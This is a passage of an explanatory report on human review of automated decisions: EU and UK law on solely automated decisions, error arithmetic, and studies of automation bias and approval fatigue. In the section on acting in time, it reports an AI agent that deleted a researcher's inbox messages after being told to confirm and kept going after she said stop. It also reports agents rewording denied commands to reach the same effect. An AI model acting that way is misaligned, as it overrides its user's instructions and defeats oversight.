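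The first step, that a score can be a decision, is the most debatable. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, noted that this condition was less clearly met than the others. In ordinary language, the bank decides and the agency advises, but the Court classified what the agency does by how the bank responds to it. The same score could therefore be a decision if the agency sells it to a bank that always follows it, but only information if the bank is more sceptical. The agency cannot tell which rules it must follow without knowing how its customers use its scores.

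This approach makes a reviewer at the bank much less useful as a way to avoid the rules. The judges did not examine whether any bank employee had enough time or authority, because they located the decision at an earlier stage, where there was no employee. But they did not explain how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it, so it is hard to tell whether a bank that rejects 70 percent of low scorers meets that test.

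It is also unclear how far the ruling extends to an organisation that calculates its own scores. The Court was worried about a gap in protection when one company can explain the score and another makes the final decision. A benefits office that runs its own fraud software does both, so there is less reason to treat the score as a separate decision, and more depends on whether its caseworkers pass the Working Party's test.

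The Court's ruling still allows an agency to produce credit scores if one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court thought that SCHUFA would need a national law authorising its scoring. It doubted that the existing German provision was enough, because that provision regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

### Proposals to change the article

EU reform has not changed Article 22 so far. The Omnibus that amended the AI Act in July 2026 did not change it. A separate proposal, which the Commission published on 19 November 2025, would amend the GDPR, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

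The Commission wanted to rewrite the article as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. It also wanted to let companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, and that the new necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

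Member states seem to have listened. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that the change to Article 22 had disappeared from a draft of the governments' first compromise text. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations with the European Parliament will begin only once its members have agreed their own position, so the final text could still differ.

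### The British test

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but it lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

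Parliament thus put into statute a word that European authorities had used only in guidance, but it also made the threshold less important. British organisations can now let machines make most significant decisions alone, as long as they inform the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The main remaining restriction concerns sensitive data. A British lender therefore rarely needs a reviewer to make an automated refusal lawful, though it can still avoid the safeguards by having one. A lender in the EU has more to gain, because a reviewer can also free it from the prohibition.

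The AEPD quotes a simple example of a decision with no human involvement from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act. A factory automatically monitors a worker's productivity and calculates the pay for each shift from the data. The law is harder to apply when a person is involved, and British institutions disagree about whether it is adequate. The ICO told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the privacy problems AI raises are not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

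The committee, whose members come from both Houses and several parties, was not persuaded. Its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (HC 160), concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

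Independence of this kind would be a hard standard to meet, because a reviewer who sees the score first can hardly avoid being influenced by it. The bank could meet it by hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision, but this would take up much of the time that the score was supposed to save.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked ministers to use their powers under the new Act to state that a human reviewer's mere presence is not enough, and to ensure that people receive enough information to challenge a decision effectively, Mondaq reports. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee also complained that British law mostly applies to AI once somebody uses it, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. A stricter test for reviewers would not solve that problem, because the lender would still have to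 make up for a score it did not design.

None of these recommendations is law. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*. Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### Does the threshold invite avoidance?

When a rule depends on whether a person took part in a decision, companies have a reason to add the cheapest person who qualifies. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argued that companies "merely need to institute human review departments" to escape the GDPR's protections. This overstated the law, because the Working Party had already ruled out token reviewers. In practice, though, the applicant sees only the refusal letter, and a regulator has to inspect the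 review department to find out what its staff do.

Clyde also argued that real review defeats the purpose of automation, because a company with enough staff to justify every decision as their own could have them make the decisions instead. This does not always follow. A bank could let software approve the clear cases and have people decide every refusal, which would still save much of the work. His example of content moderation is more convincing. Software on a social network removes some suspect posts at once and sends others to moderators, so the moderators have no say over the posts it removes or misses.

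There is much less evidence about what companies intend. Clyde names no company that hired reviewers to avoid Article 22. SCHUFA did point to its customers' decisions when OQ asked for an explanation, but credit agencies and lenders have commercial reasons to divide their work this way, and the Court wrote only of a risk of circumvention.

A Polish case shows how review can become nominal without any such plan. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories, and their advisers had formal authority to override it. Heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often prevented them from doing so, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's summary of work by the European Data Protection Supervisor. Ordinary underfunding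 could explain this. To prove that a company was trying to avoid the rules, an investigator would need something like internal emails, or records of how the company changed its review process after taking legal advice. Regulators usually don't need such proof, because the Working Party's test depends on what the reviewer can do, not why the company hired her.

### One loan refusal, three reviewers

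Suppose a woman applies for a €12,000 car loan. The bank buys her score from a credit agency, and the score is below the bank's minimum. One of three employees looks at the application, and the bank then refuses the loan.

Nina sees the score and a button marked "confirm". She has no power to approve anyone below the limit.

Paul is a trained loan officer who has the applicant's bank statements and the authority to approve the loan. He has three minutes for each file and must write a justification whenever he departs from the score. He has approved two of the last 500 applicants with low scores.

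Ruth has the same training and powers as Paul, but she has forty minutes and nobody penalises her for disagreeing. She calls the applicant and learns that the low score is largely due to an old phone bill, which the applicant has since paid. Ruth disregards the bill but refuses the loan, because the repayments would take more than half of what the applicant has left after rent. She approves about a quarter of applicants with low scores.

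| Question | Nina | Paul | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the bank's refusal solely automated under the Working Party's test? | Yes, she cannot change it | Probably, because he lacks time and independence | No |
| Is the agency's score a decision under SCHUFA? | Yes, if the bank almost always follows it | Yes, on his record | Probably not, if her colleagues work as she does |
| Is there meaningful human involvement under the British Act? | No | Open to argument, though heavy reliance on profiling counts against it | Yes |

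Nina's bank has not necessarily broken the law. It could argue that an automated decision was necessary for the contract, but it would then have to let any applicant who complained put their case to a reviewer like Ruth, with real power to change the result.

Paul's case is difficult because his bank would point to his training and his two approvals, while a regulator would point to the three minutes. His low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that he neglects the files, but the reason for it hardly matters for the agency, because the Court asked how strongly lenders rely on the score. A bank that refuses 498 of 500 low scorers relies on it almost completely. The applicant might therefore be entitled to an explanation from the agency even if the bank convinced a judge that Paul had reviewed her file properly.

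Ruth gives the application the most careful review, but her involvement removes the applicant's right under Article 22 to contest the decision. If Ruth misread the bank statements, the applicant would have to rely on other rules, such as the general right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, or on the bank's complaints procedure.

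## How well people catch a system's errors

A reviewer with plenty of time, training and authority may still make a bank's decisions less accurate. She corrects some of the system's errors but also overturns some correct decisions, and any estimate of her usefulness has to count both.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer checks them all and catches 40 percent of the errors, so 30 remain. She also wrongly overturns 3 percent of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 28.5 errors on average. The average total is then 58.5 errors, compared with 50 without her review.

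In general, let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term covers the errors she misses and the second the errors she adds. Review improves accuracy only if she removes more errors than she adds, that is, if *eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*. Dividing both sides by *ef* gives *h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*. With a 5 percent error rate, the right-hand side is 19, so she must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. The reviewer in the example is only about 13 times as likely. To break even, she would have to catch 57 percent of the errors, or wrongly overturn only 2.1 percent of the correct decisions.

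The same reviewer would be useful with a less accurate system. She corrects as many errors as she introduces when the system's error rate, *e*, equals *f*/(*h* + *f*), which is about 7 percent for her values of *h* and *f*.

| System's errors per 1,000 decisions | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 70 | 28 | 27.9 | 69.9 |
| 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
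| 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 |

If a reviewer keeps catching the same share of errors and wrongly overriding the same share of correct outputs, the total number of errors falls as the system improves, although she does more and more harm compared with leaving the system alone. *Humanwashing*, by Wilson and colleagues, suggests that better models may lead to poorer outcomes when people review them, but this would happen only if the reviewer changed too, for example by catching far fewer errors once they had become rare.

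Michigan's MIDAS system had an error rate of 93 percent, so even a reviewer who overturned its findings at random would have improved accuracy.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but they seldom are. In the first example, the reviewer is still worth having if the average error she corrects is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as the average error she adds. A benefits office could reasonably judge that it is if she mainly prevents wrongful stops and occasionally lets a fraudulent claim through.

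### Noticing that something is wrong

The reviewer of a reliable system rarely sees an error, and people find it hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens. Some of the most recent evidence comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending emails. Many agents ask the user for permission before each action, which makes the user a human in the loop in the strict sense.

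Users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show how well users catch dangerous ones. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

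Anthropic used this study to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment and had less to lose than people working on their own projects, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Even if ordinary users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

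People did better in a smaller experiment with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3 percent of these overreaching actions. Some of the difference may be because they had far fewer requests to read than a programmer does and Yan described each action in plain language.

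A prompt can also hide the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative. In one example, a request to run a setup script looked routine, but the script contained arbitrary code. Even a perfectly attentive user would have approved it unless they opened the file.

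Developers call the decline in attention "approval fatigue." *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity identify it as a core weakness of confirmation prompts, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce it. Approval fatigue also makes records of past approvals hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit or a need to keep moving rather than from trust. A tool that learns which actions to allow from such approvals could treat a user's inattention as a preference.

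People may not catch large errors any more often than small ones. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants monitored an algorithm's estimates of how well other people had performed. They adjusted 64 percent of the estimates with small errors and 60 percent of those with large errors, where the algorithm was off by at least 26 percentile points. When they adjusted an estimate, they changed it by an average of 11.3 points if the error was small and 9.6 points if it was large. Even in the right direction, a 9.6-point change would leave most of a large error in place.

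### Forming an independent view

A reviewer who sees the system's answer first may never work out her own. Reasons include automation bias and anchoring, which is the tendency to start from the first information one receives and adjust too little.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it matters if people see an AI system's rating before or after making their own judgment. In the study, 150 people in Spain judged defendants in three criminal cases from witness testimony. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. Half of the participants saw the rating first, and the others judged first.

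When the AI was wrong, 66.2 percent of participants who judged the case before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who saw the rating first. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2 percent of participants who saw the ratings first judged both correctly, compared with 35.1 percent of the others. Correct and incorrect ratings both influenced participants, who could not tell well enough which ones to resist.

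Judging first protected people less than this comparison suggests. When they then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or modify it, the share who were right fell to 43.2 percent. In the group that saw the rating first, 34.2 percent were right at this step, and the difference was not statistically significant. A bank that hides the credit score until the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision would therefore need to use that decision, for example by sending the case to a second person whenever the decision conflicts with the score.

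The experiment also shows that rejecting a wrong answer is easier than finding the right one. Of the 150 participants, 25 accepted the AI's wrong rating and only 58 replaced it with the right one. The remaining 67 must have chosen "medium", the only other option. In the error formula, these 67 would count as having missed the error, because *h* includes only errors that people replace with the correct decision.

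Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases, clearer testimony and a guilt scale from 0 to 100. When the testimony pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, participants who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave an average guilt rating of 18.1, and those who saw it first gave 28.2. The wrong rating influenced the second group, but both groups leaned clearly towards innocence, so strong evidence in the file seems to limit the effect of an AI's error.

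The participants were not judges or officials, and nobody's freedom was at stake. Other experiments in criminal justice have found much less deference. Agudo and colleagues cite one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's prediction, and rarely changed their minds. Those participants knew that the program was right only 68 percent of the time, which probably made them more sceptical.

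### Deciding to disagree

Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend. They disagree with it in only 3.2 percent of cases, according to research that Agudo and colleagues cite, even though fewer than two in ten of the inmates it classifies as high risk do reoffend. The system does not display this figure, so the officials probably don't know it. But the 3.2 percent covers all ratings, and the system may be much better at identifying low-risk inmates.

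A high rate of disagreement with a system does not guarantee good oversight either. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group had no AI. Another received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

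The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Without AI, they had favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women, and its advice also counted against Italian applicants. The warning evidently did not enable people to filter out the bias.

Yet participants often went against the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants were paid according to how well their chosen applicant had performed, and most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Because they often disagreed with the AI in the wrong cases, they let discrimination through and lost the benefit of accurate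 advice.

Pressure from the organisation can discourage useful disagreement. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and did not seem willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are.

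In an experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Without advice, or with neutral advice, they selected White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 percent of the time. People were sometimes swayed even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

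The CV screeners may have deferred so much more than the Italian and German professionals because the candidates in this experiment had similar qualifications, so the advice could easily decide the choice. The professionals could see differences in education, income and interview scores. The candidates' similarity also meant that no single recommendation looked wrong. A reviewer who handles one file at a time doesn't see the bias, because detecting it requires counting recommendations across many files.

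People object more readily when they can judge what they are being asked to approve. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans its programming agent presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests to carry out individual actions. Users can see from a plan what the agent is trying to achieve and compare that with what they want. Many of these rejections probably reflect preferences rather than safety concerns, but they show that the same users can read a proposal and refuse it.

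### Acting in time

A correct objection can't prevent harm that has already happened, as in the Autopilot crashes. The same problem can arise with AI agents. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and kept going after she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text in a conversation, with no technical barrier to enforce it.

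Refusing an action may not prevent it. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for alternative paths when a user denies permission. A user who refuses a command to delete a folder may soon face a differently worded command with the same effect, and has to recognise it as the same request.

Many experienced users watch an agent work instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its programming agent let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring and argues that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, rather than approve every action.

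This is a sensible aim, but interruption rates are weak evidence that users achieve it. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Preventing harm was not among the five most common reasons. Users evidently watch whether the work is going well, but they may or may not spot a dangerous command before it runs.

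Taking over also requires skill, which people can lose if the system does the work for years. The experiments described here last minutes or hours, so they cannot measure this loss. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that supervisors regularly do the task without AI. In the benefits office, each caseworker might assess a few claims a week with the score switched off. This would also show the office how accurate its staff are on their own, which it needs to know to judge whether their review adds anything.

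### People, systems and both together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have pooled the experimental results twice, using Hedges' *g*. This measure expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so results from different tasks can be compared. A positive value here means that people and AI together performed better than the alternative.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people or AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger in tasks that required a choice between fixed options, which is what most reviewers do (*g* = −0.27). In tasks that involved creating something,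 such as a text or an image, the average difference from the better of the two was positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time:

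| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. By the error formula, the people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors to bring its error rate down from 27 percent to 10 percent. The people judging hotel reviews must have wrongly overturned at least 5 percent of the AI's correct answers, and more if they caught any of its errors.

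These experiments mostly used systems that are now out of date, but results for newer ones follow the same pattern. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported in *AutoAnalysis* on generative AI, using results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so the data may contain mistakes. The second comparison also uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone.

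Neither analysis proves that a given office should dismiss its reviewers. Results vary widely between experiments, and many participants were students or people paid to do online tasks, not experienced caseworkers. The "better partner" is also known only in hindsight, so an office that has never measured its system's error rate cannot tell which of the two to choose.

### Conditions under which review helps

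Review is most promising when the reviewer has information the system lacks. For example, the loan officer who learned about the paid phone bill could correct a specific error and had little reason to overturn other scores.

Giving people and AI separate parts of a task may work better than having both make the whole decision. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that dividing the work this way was associated with better results, whether they compared the combination with people alone or with whichever of people or AI did better alone. In 2024 they had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to establish a benefit. The 2026 finding is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

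In the 2024 analysis, whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when it gave explanations. But the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment still absorbed the generic AI's bias when the explanations on screen showed how gender and nationality had affected each grade.

Short interventions before the task can help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports experiments in which non-experts did a simulated medical task and picked up less bias from the AI if they had been warned about its errors. In the CV-screening experiment, participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were up to 13 percent more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. Neither result shows how long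 the effect lasts, and the warning about the generic AI in the Joint Research Centre's experiment was not enough.

In Yan's experiment, reducing the number of prompts, a possible remedy for fatigue, did not guarantee more careful answers. Some participants set standing rules telling the agent to "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The number of prompts fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, yet these participants blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those asked to approve every action. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment cannot show which feature made people more permissive.

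*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting test cases in the reviewer's ordinary work and treating a miss as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a change of task or retraining. It also recommends that the reviewer not benefit from approval. These proposals are untested. Planted cases would let an office estimate *h* under normal working conditions, which AESIA's forced-error test does not. To estimate *f*, the office would have to recheck a sample of the decisions that reviewers overturned.

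### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Because reviewers have other roles besides correcting errors, an office might accept 58.5 errors per thousand instead of 50 if every claimant gets a hearing in return. It should know that it is accepting more errors, and check that claimants actually get the hearing.

The reassurance people get from human monitoring is a more doubtful benefit. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people were more willing to use an algorithm's recommendations when a human monitored them, although the monitoring made the recommendations less accurate. An office that measures success by how readily staff or claimants accept its decisions could therefore conclude that its reviewers are doing well while they are adding errors.

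When the law or an ethical objection rules out leaving a decision to a machine, the proper comparison is between a person working with an AI system and a person working alone. On that comparison, both of Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses favour giving the person the system.

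## What designers settle before the operator arrives

Real reviewers seldom have as much freedom as the one who checked 1,000 decisions, who saw every case and could overturn any of them. Before a caseworker first logs in, other people have decided which files reach her, what her screen shows, what happens if she does nothing, how long she has and what she can change. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses the term "anticipatory oversight" for one part of this work, in which people set the range of permissible actions before a system runs or between runs.

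### Which cases, and how long for each

Suppose the benefits office refers to a reviewer only the 100 cases its system is least certain about, and these contain 20 of the 50 errors. Even a perfect reviewer would miss the other 30 because she never sees them. If one reviewer instead sees all 1,000 cases in an eight-hour day, she can in principle catch any of the 50 errors, but she has only 28.8 seconds per case.

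| Cases referred | Errors among them | Time per case | Errors left by a perfect reviewer | Errors left by the earlier reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 28.8 seconds | 0 | 58.5 |
| The 100 least certain | 20 | 4.8 minutes | 30 | 44.4 |
| 100 at random | 5 | 4.8 minutes | 45 | 50.9 |

The last column assumes the reviewer from the earlier example, who corrects 40 percent of the errors she sees and overturns 3 percent of the correct decisions. She makes the results worse if she reviews everything, but better if she sees only the uncertain cases, because the system gets a fifth of those wrong. The person who sets the referral rule therefore determines whether she improves the results. In practice her accuracy would change too. She would have ten times as long for each file, but the cases that are difficult for the system may also be difficult for her.

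Referral catches an error only if the system rates that decision as uncertain. If it has merged the records of two claimants with the same name, it may rate its decision as certain, and the case will never reach her. The office can find such errors only by also checking some of the 900 high-confidence decisions. A random sample of 50 a day would contain fewer than two errors on average, so checking it would correct few of them, but after a month the office could roughly estimate how many it was missing.

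### What the operator sees and can do

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) quotes four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to influence the system, knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Training and character matter for self-control and intentions, but the overseer's power and knowledge depend largely on whoever builds the system and organises the work.

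The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral, which Chiodo, Müller and colleagues recount in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, shows the effect of a poor display. The detection system sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without the exact location. The employee on duty, who was in his third day in the job, sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first detection. Such alarms in France do not call the brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts, so by default no call was made while people looked for the fire.

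A caseworker reviewing a system's output needs more than a score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing the system's confidence, its known limits and the main factors behind the output at the moment of decision. But a fuller display can also make her judgment less independent. If the screen describes a claimant's home as an "irregular household", she may judge that label rather than the tenancy agreement it was based on. A link to the agreement would help if she has time to read it.

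Defaults matter most on the busiest days, when operators are most likely to run out of time. If the caseworker has read 700 of her 1,000 files by the evening, the designer has already decided what happens to the other 300. The software can let the system's decisions take effect overnight or keep the payments going until someone has read the files.

The available commands also limit her. With only "confirm" and "reject" on the screen, she cannot ask for a missing payslip or suspend part of a payment. For agents that operate a computer, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends previewing the plan, letting the user pause or take over, and preferring reversible actions, such as saving a draft or moving a file to the recycle bin. Reversible actions are especially useful because a user who notices a mistake late still has a chance to correct it.

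Updates can make an experienced operator less accurate. A caseworker may have learned to distrust high scores for people who have recently moved house. If the provider corrects this weakness and nobody tells her, she will keep overturning those scores, which are now right. An update that introduces a new weakness is worse, because she has no reason to look for it. The provider has to tell the office what is different, and the office has to tell the caseworkers, ideally with a few examples of decisions that have changed.

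### A formal account of the loop

Chiodo and colleagues describe these arrangements with ideas from computability theory, the mathematical study of what step-by-step procedures can compute. They use the "oracle machine", an imaginary computer that can pause, send a question to an outside source, called the oracle, and continue with the answer. In their account, the computer is the automated part of the system and the oracle is the person. Calling the person an oracle means only that the developer cannot predict the answer, which may be wrong, and has to design the system to work with whatever comes back.

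They distinguish three main set-ups and illustrate them with a route planner:

- **Trivial monitoring.** The planner proposes one route, which the driver can take or ignore. The person can stop the process but not otherwise influence it. Mathematically, the machine computes a total function, which means that each input has a fixed output whatever the person thinks.
- **Endpoint action.** The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. The machine asks a single question at the end, and the answer is the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, a way of solving one problem by converting it into a single question about another.
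- **Involved interaction.** The driver says that she wants to visit her sister. The planner asks when, with whom and with how much luggage, and may end up suggesting the train. Each question can depend on earlier answers, and nobody fixes their number beforehand. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, which allows any number of questions along the way.

Only a "real query" counts as involvement. The machine must be able to continue in different ways after the answer, and these must not all lead to the same set of possible results. This rules out common pretences such as making a caseworker click through ten screens when the payment stops whatever she clicks. Proving that a query is real can be difficult because an inspector has to know what the software would have done after every other answer.

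In the formalism, stopping produces no output, so it does not count as an answer. This makes sense for a calculation but less so for a benefits office. A caseworker who can only block the system's proposals to stop benefit payments is a trivial monitor under this definition, yet whenever she uses her veto, a claimant keeps an income. Chiodo and colleagues do acknowledge that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role.

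Chiodo and colleagues think that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, and they want regulators to encourage it. They argue mathematically that a machine can solve more problems with a given oracle if it may ask repeatedly. But solving more problems does not mean making fewer mistakes. If a person answers each of 20 independent questions correctly 98 percent of the time, the chance that all 20 answers are right is only about 67 percent. They accept that fatigue and bias can build up over a long exchange.

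Some questions are better settled before the system is in use. A credit-scoring system, for example, might prompt the lender to decide whether an applicant's postcode is relevant. If loan officers decide this separately for each applicant, two people in the same street may be treated differently. The lender would do better to decide once, for all applicants, when it specifies the system.

Practical limits matter as much as the formal type of set-up. Answering twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance gives the same information as choosing one option from a list of 1,048,576, but a person can only practically do the first. Chiodo and colleagues therefore combine their set-ups with a list of ways human involvement fails. The benefits-office examples below are illustrations.

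| Where the failure lies | Some of the failures they list | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Machine components | Biased outputs, unexpected inputs | The score is wrong for people with two surnames |
| Process and workflow | Too little time or power, late notification | The file arrives after the payment has stopped |
| Human–machine interface | Incomplete outputs, poor training | The screen shows a score without the evidence |
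| Human component | Fatigue, automation bias, lack of courage | A caseworker approves the last fifty files unread |
| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws, political pressure | A minister demands more fraud findings |

The list grew out of ethics consultations that one co-author held with more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022. Developers repeatedly said that a given problem would be human error and therefore not their responsibility. Because the list draws on one adviser's experience, it cannot show how common each failure is. It does show that the label "human error" explains little, since fatigue and automation bias often result from a workload and a screen that someone other than the operator chose.

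### Does a clearer process blur responsibility?

Chiodo and colleagues also claim an "unavoidable" trade-off between explaining an outcome and assigning responsibility for it. Every real query reveals something about what the machine is doing, so a long exchange breaks one opaque process into several smaller ones. But each answer changes the next question, and each question changes how the person sees the case, so even a complete log may not show which step led to a bad result. When the person makes a single decision at the end, their contribution is clear.

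A simple system can avoid the trade-off. Suppose the benefits office adds up points for five published facts about a claim, and an official then makes one final decision. The claimant can follow every step, and the official's part in the outcome is clear. The argument can therefore apply only to systems that are hard to follow.

For those systems, logs can be more useful than Chiodo and colleagues suggest. Their theoretical machine is deterministic, so the same input and answers always give the same result. If the provider has kept a copy of the software and a record of the exchange, an investigator can rerun the case with a different last answer and see whether the result changes. Earlier answers are harder to test, because a different reply might have led to questions the caseworker was never asked. Either of two answers might also have been enough on its own to cause the error. Some uncertainty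 will remain, but how much depends partly on what the provider decided to record.

A single final decision is also a misleading guide to who is responsible because, like a required signature, it may identify the wrong person. Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn against making the last person to act a scapegoat.

Responsibility does not always require a single decisive cause. Chiodo and colleagues cite British cases about mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos, in which several employers had exposed workers and doctors could not tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk, sometimes in proportion to the length of exposure, so an employer responsible for 30 percent of the exposure paid 30 percent of the damages. Chiodo and colleagues suggest a similar approach to involved interaction. If this worked, courts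 could assign liability even where they could not separate the causes, and the trade-off would matter much less. The comparison is imperfect because the effects of a confusing screen and a tired reviewer cannot be measured in a common unit, such as years of exposure.

Long exchanges with an opaque system can make it harder to find the step that caused a particular error, so designers should plan for that when they decide what to log.

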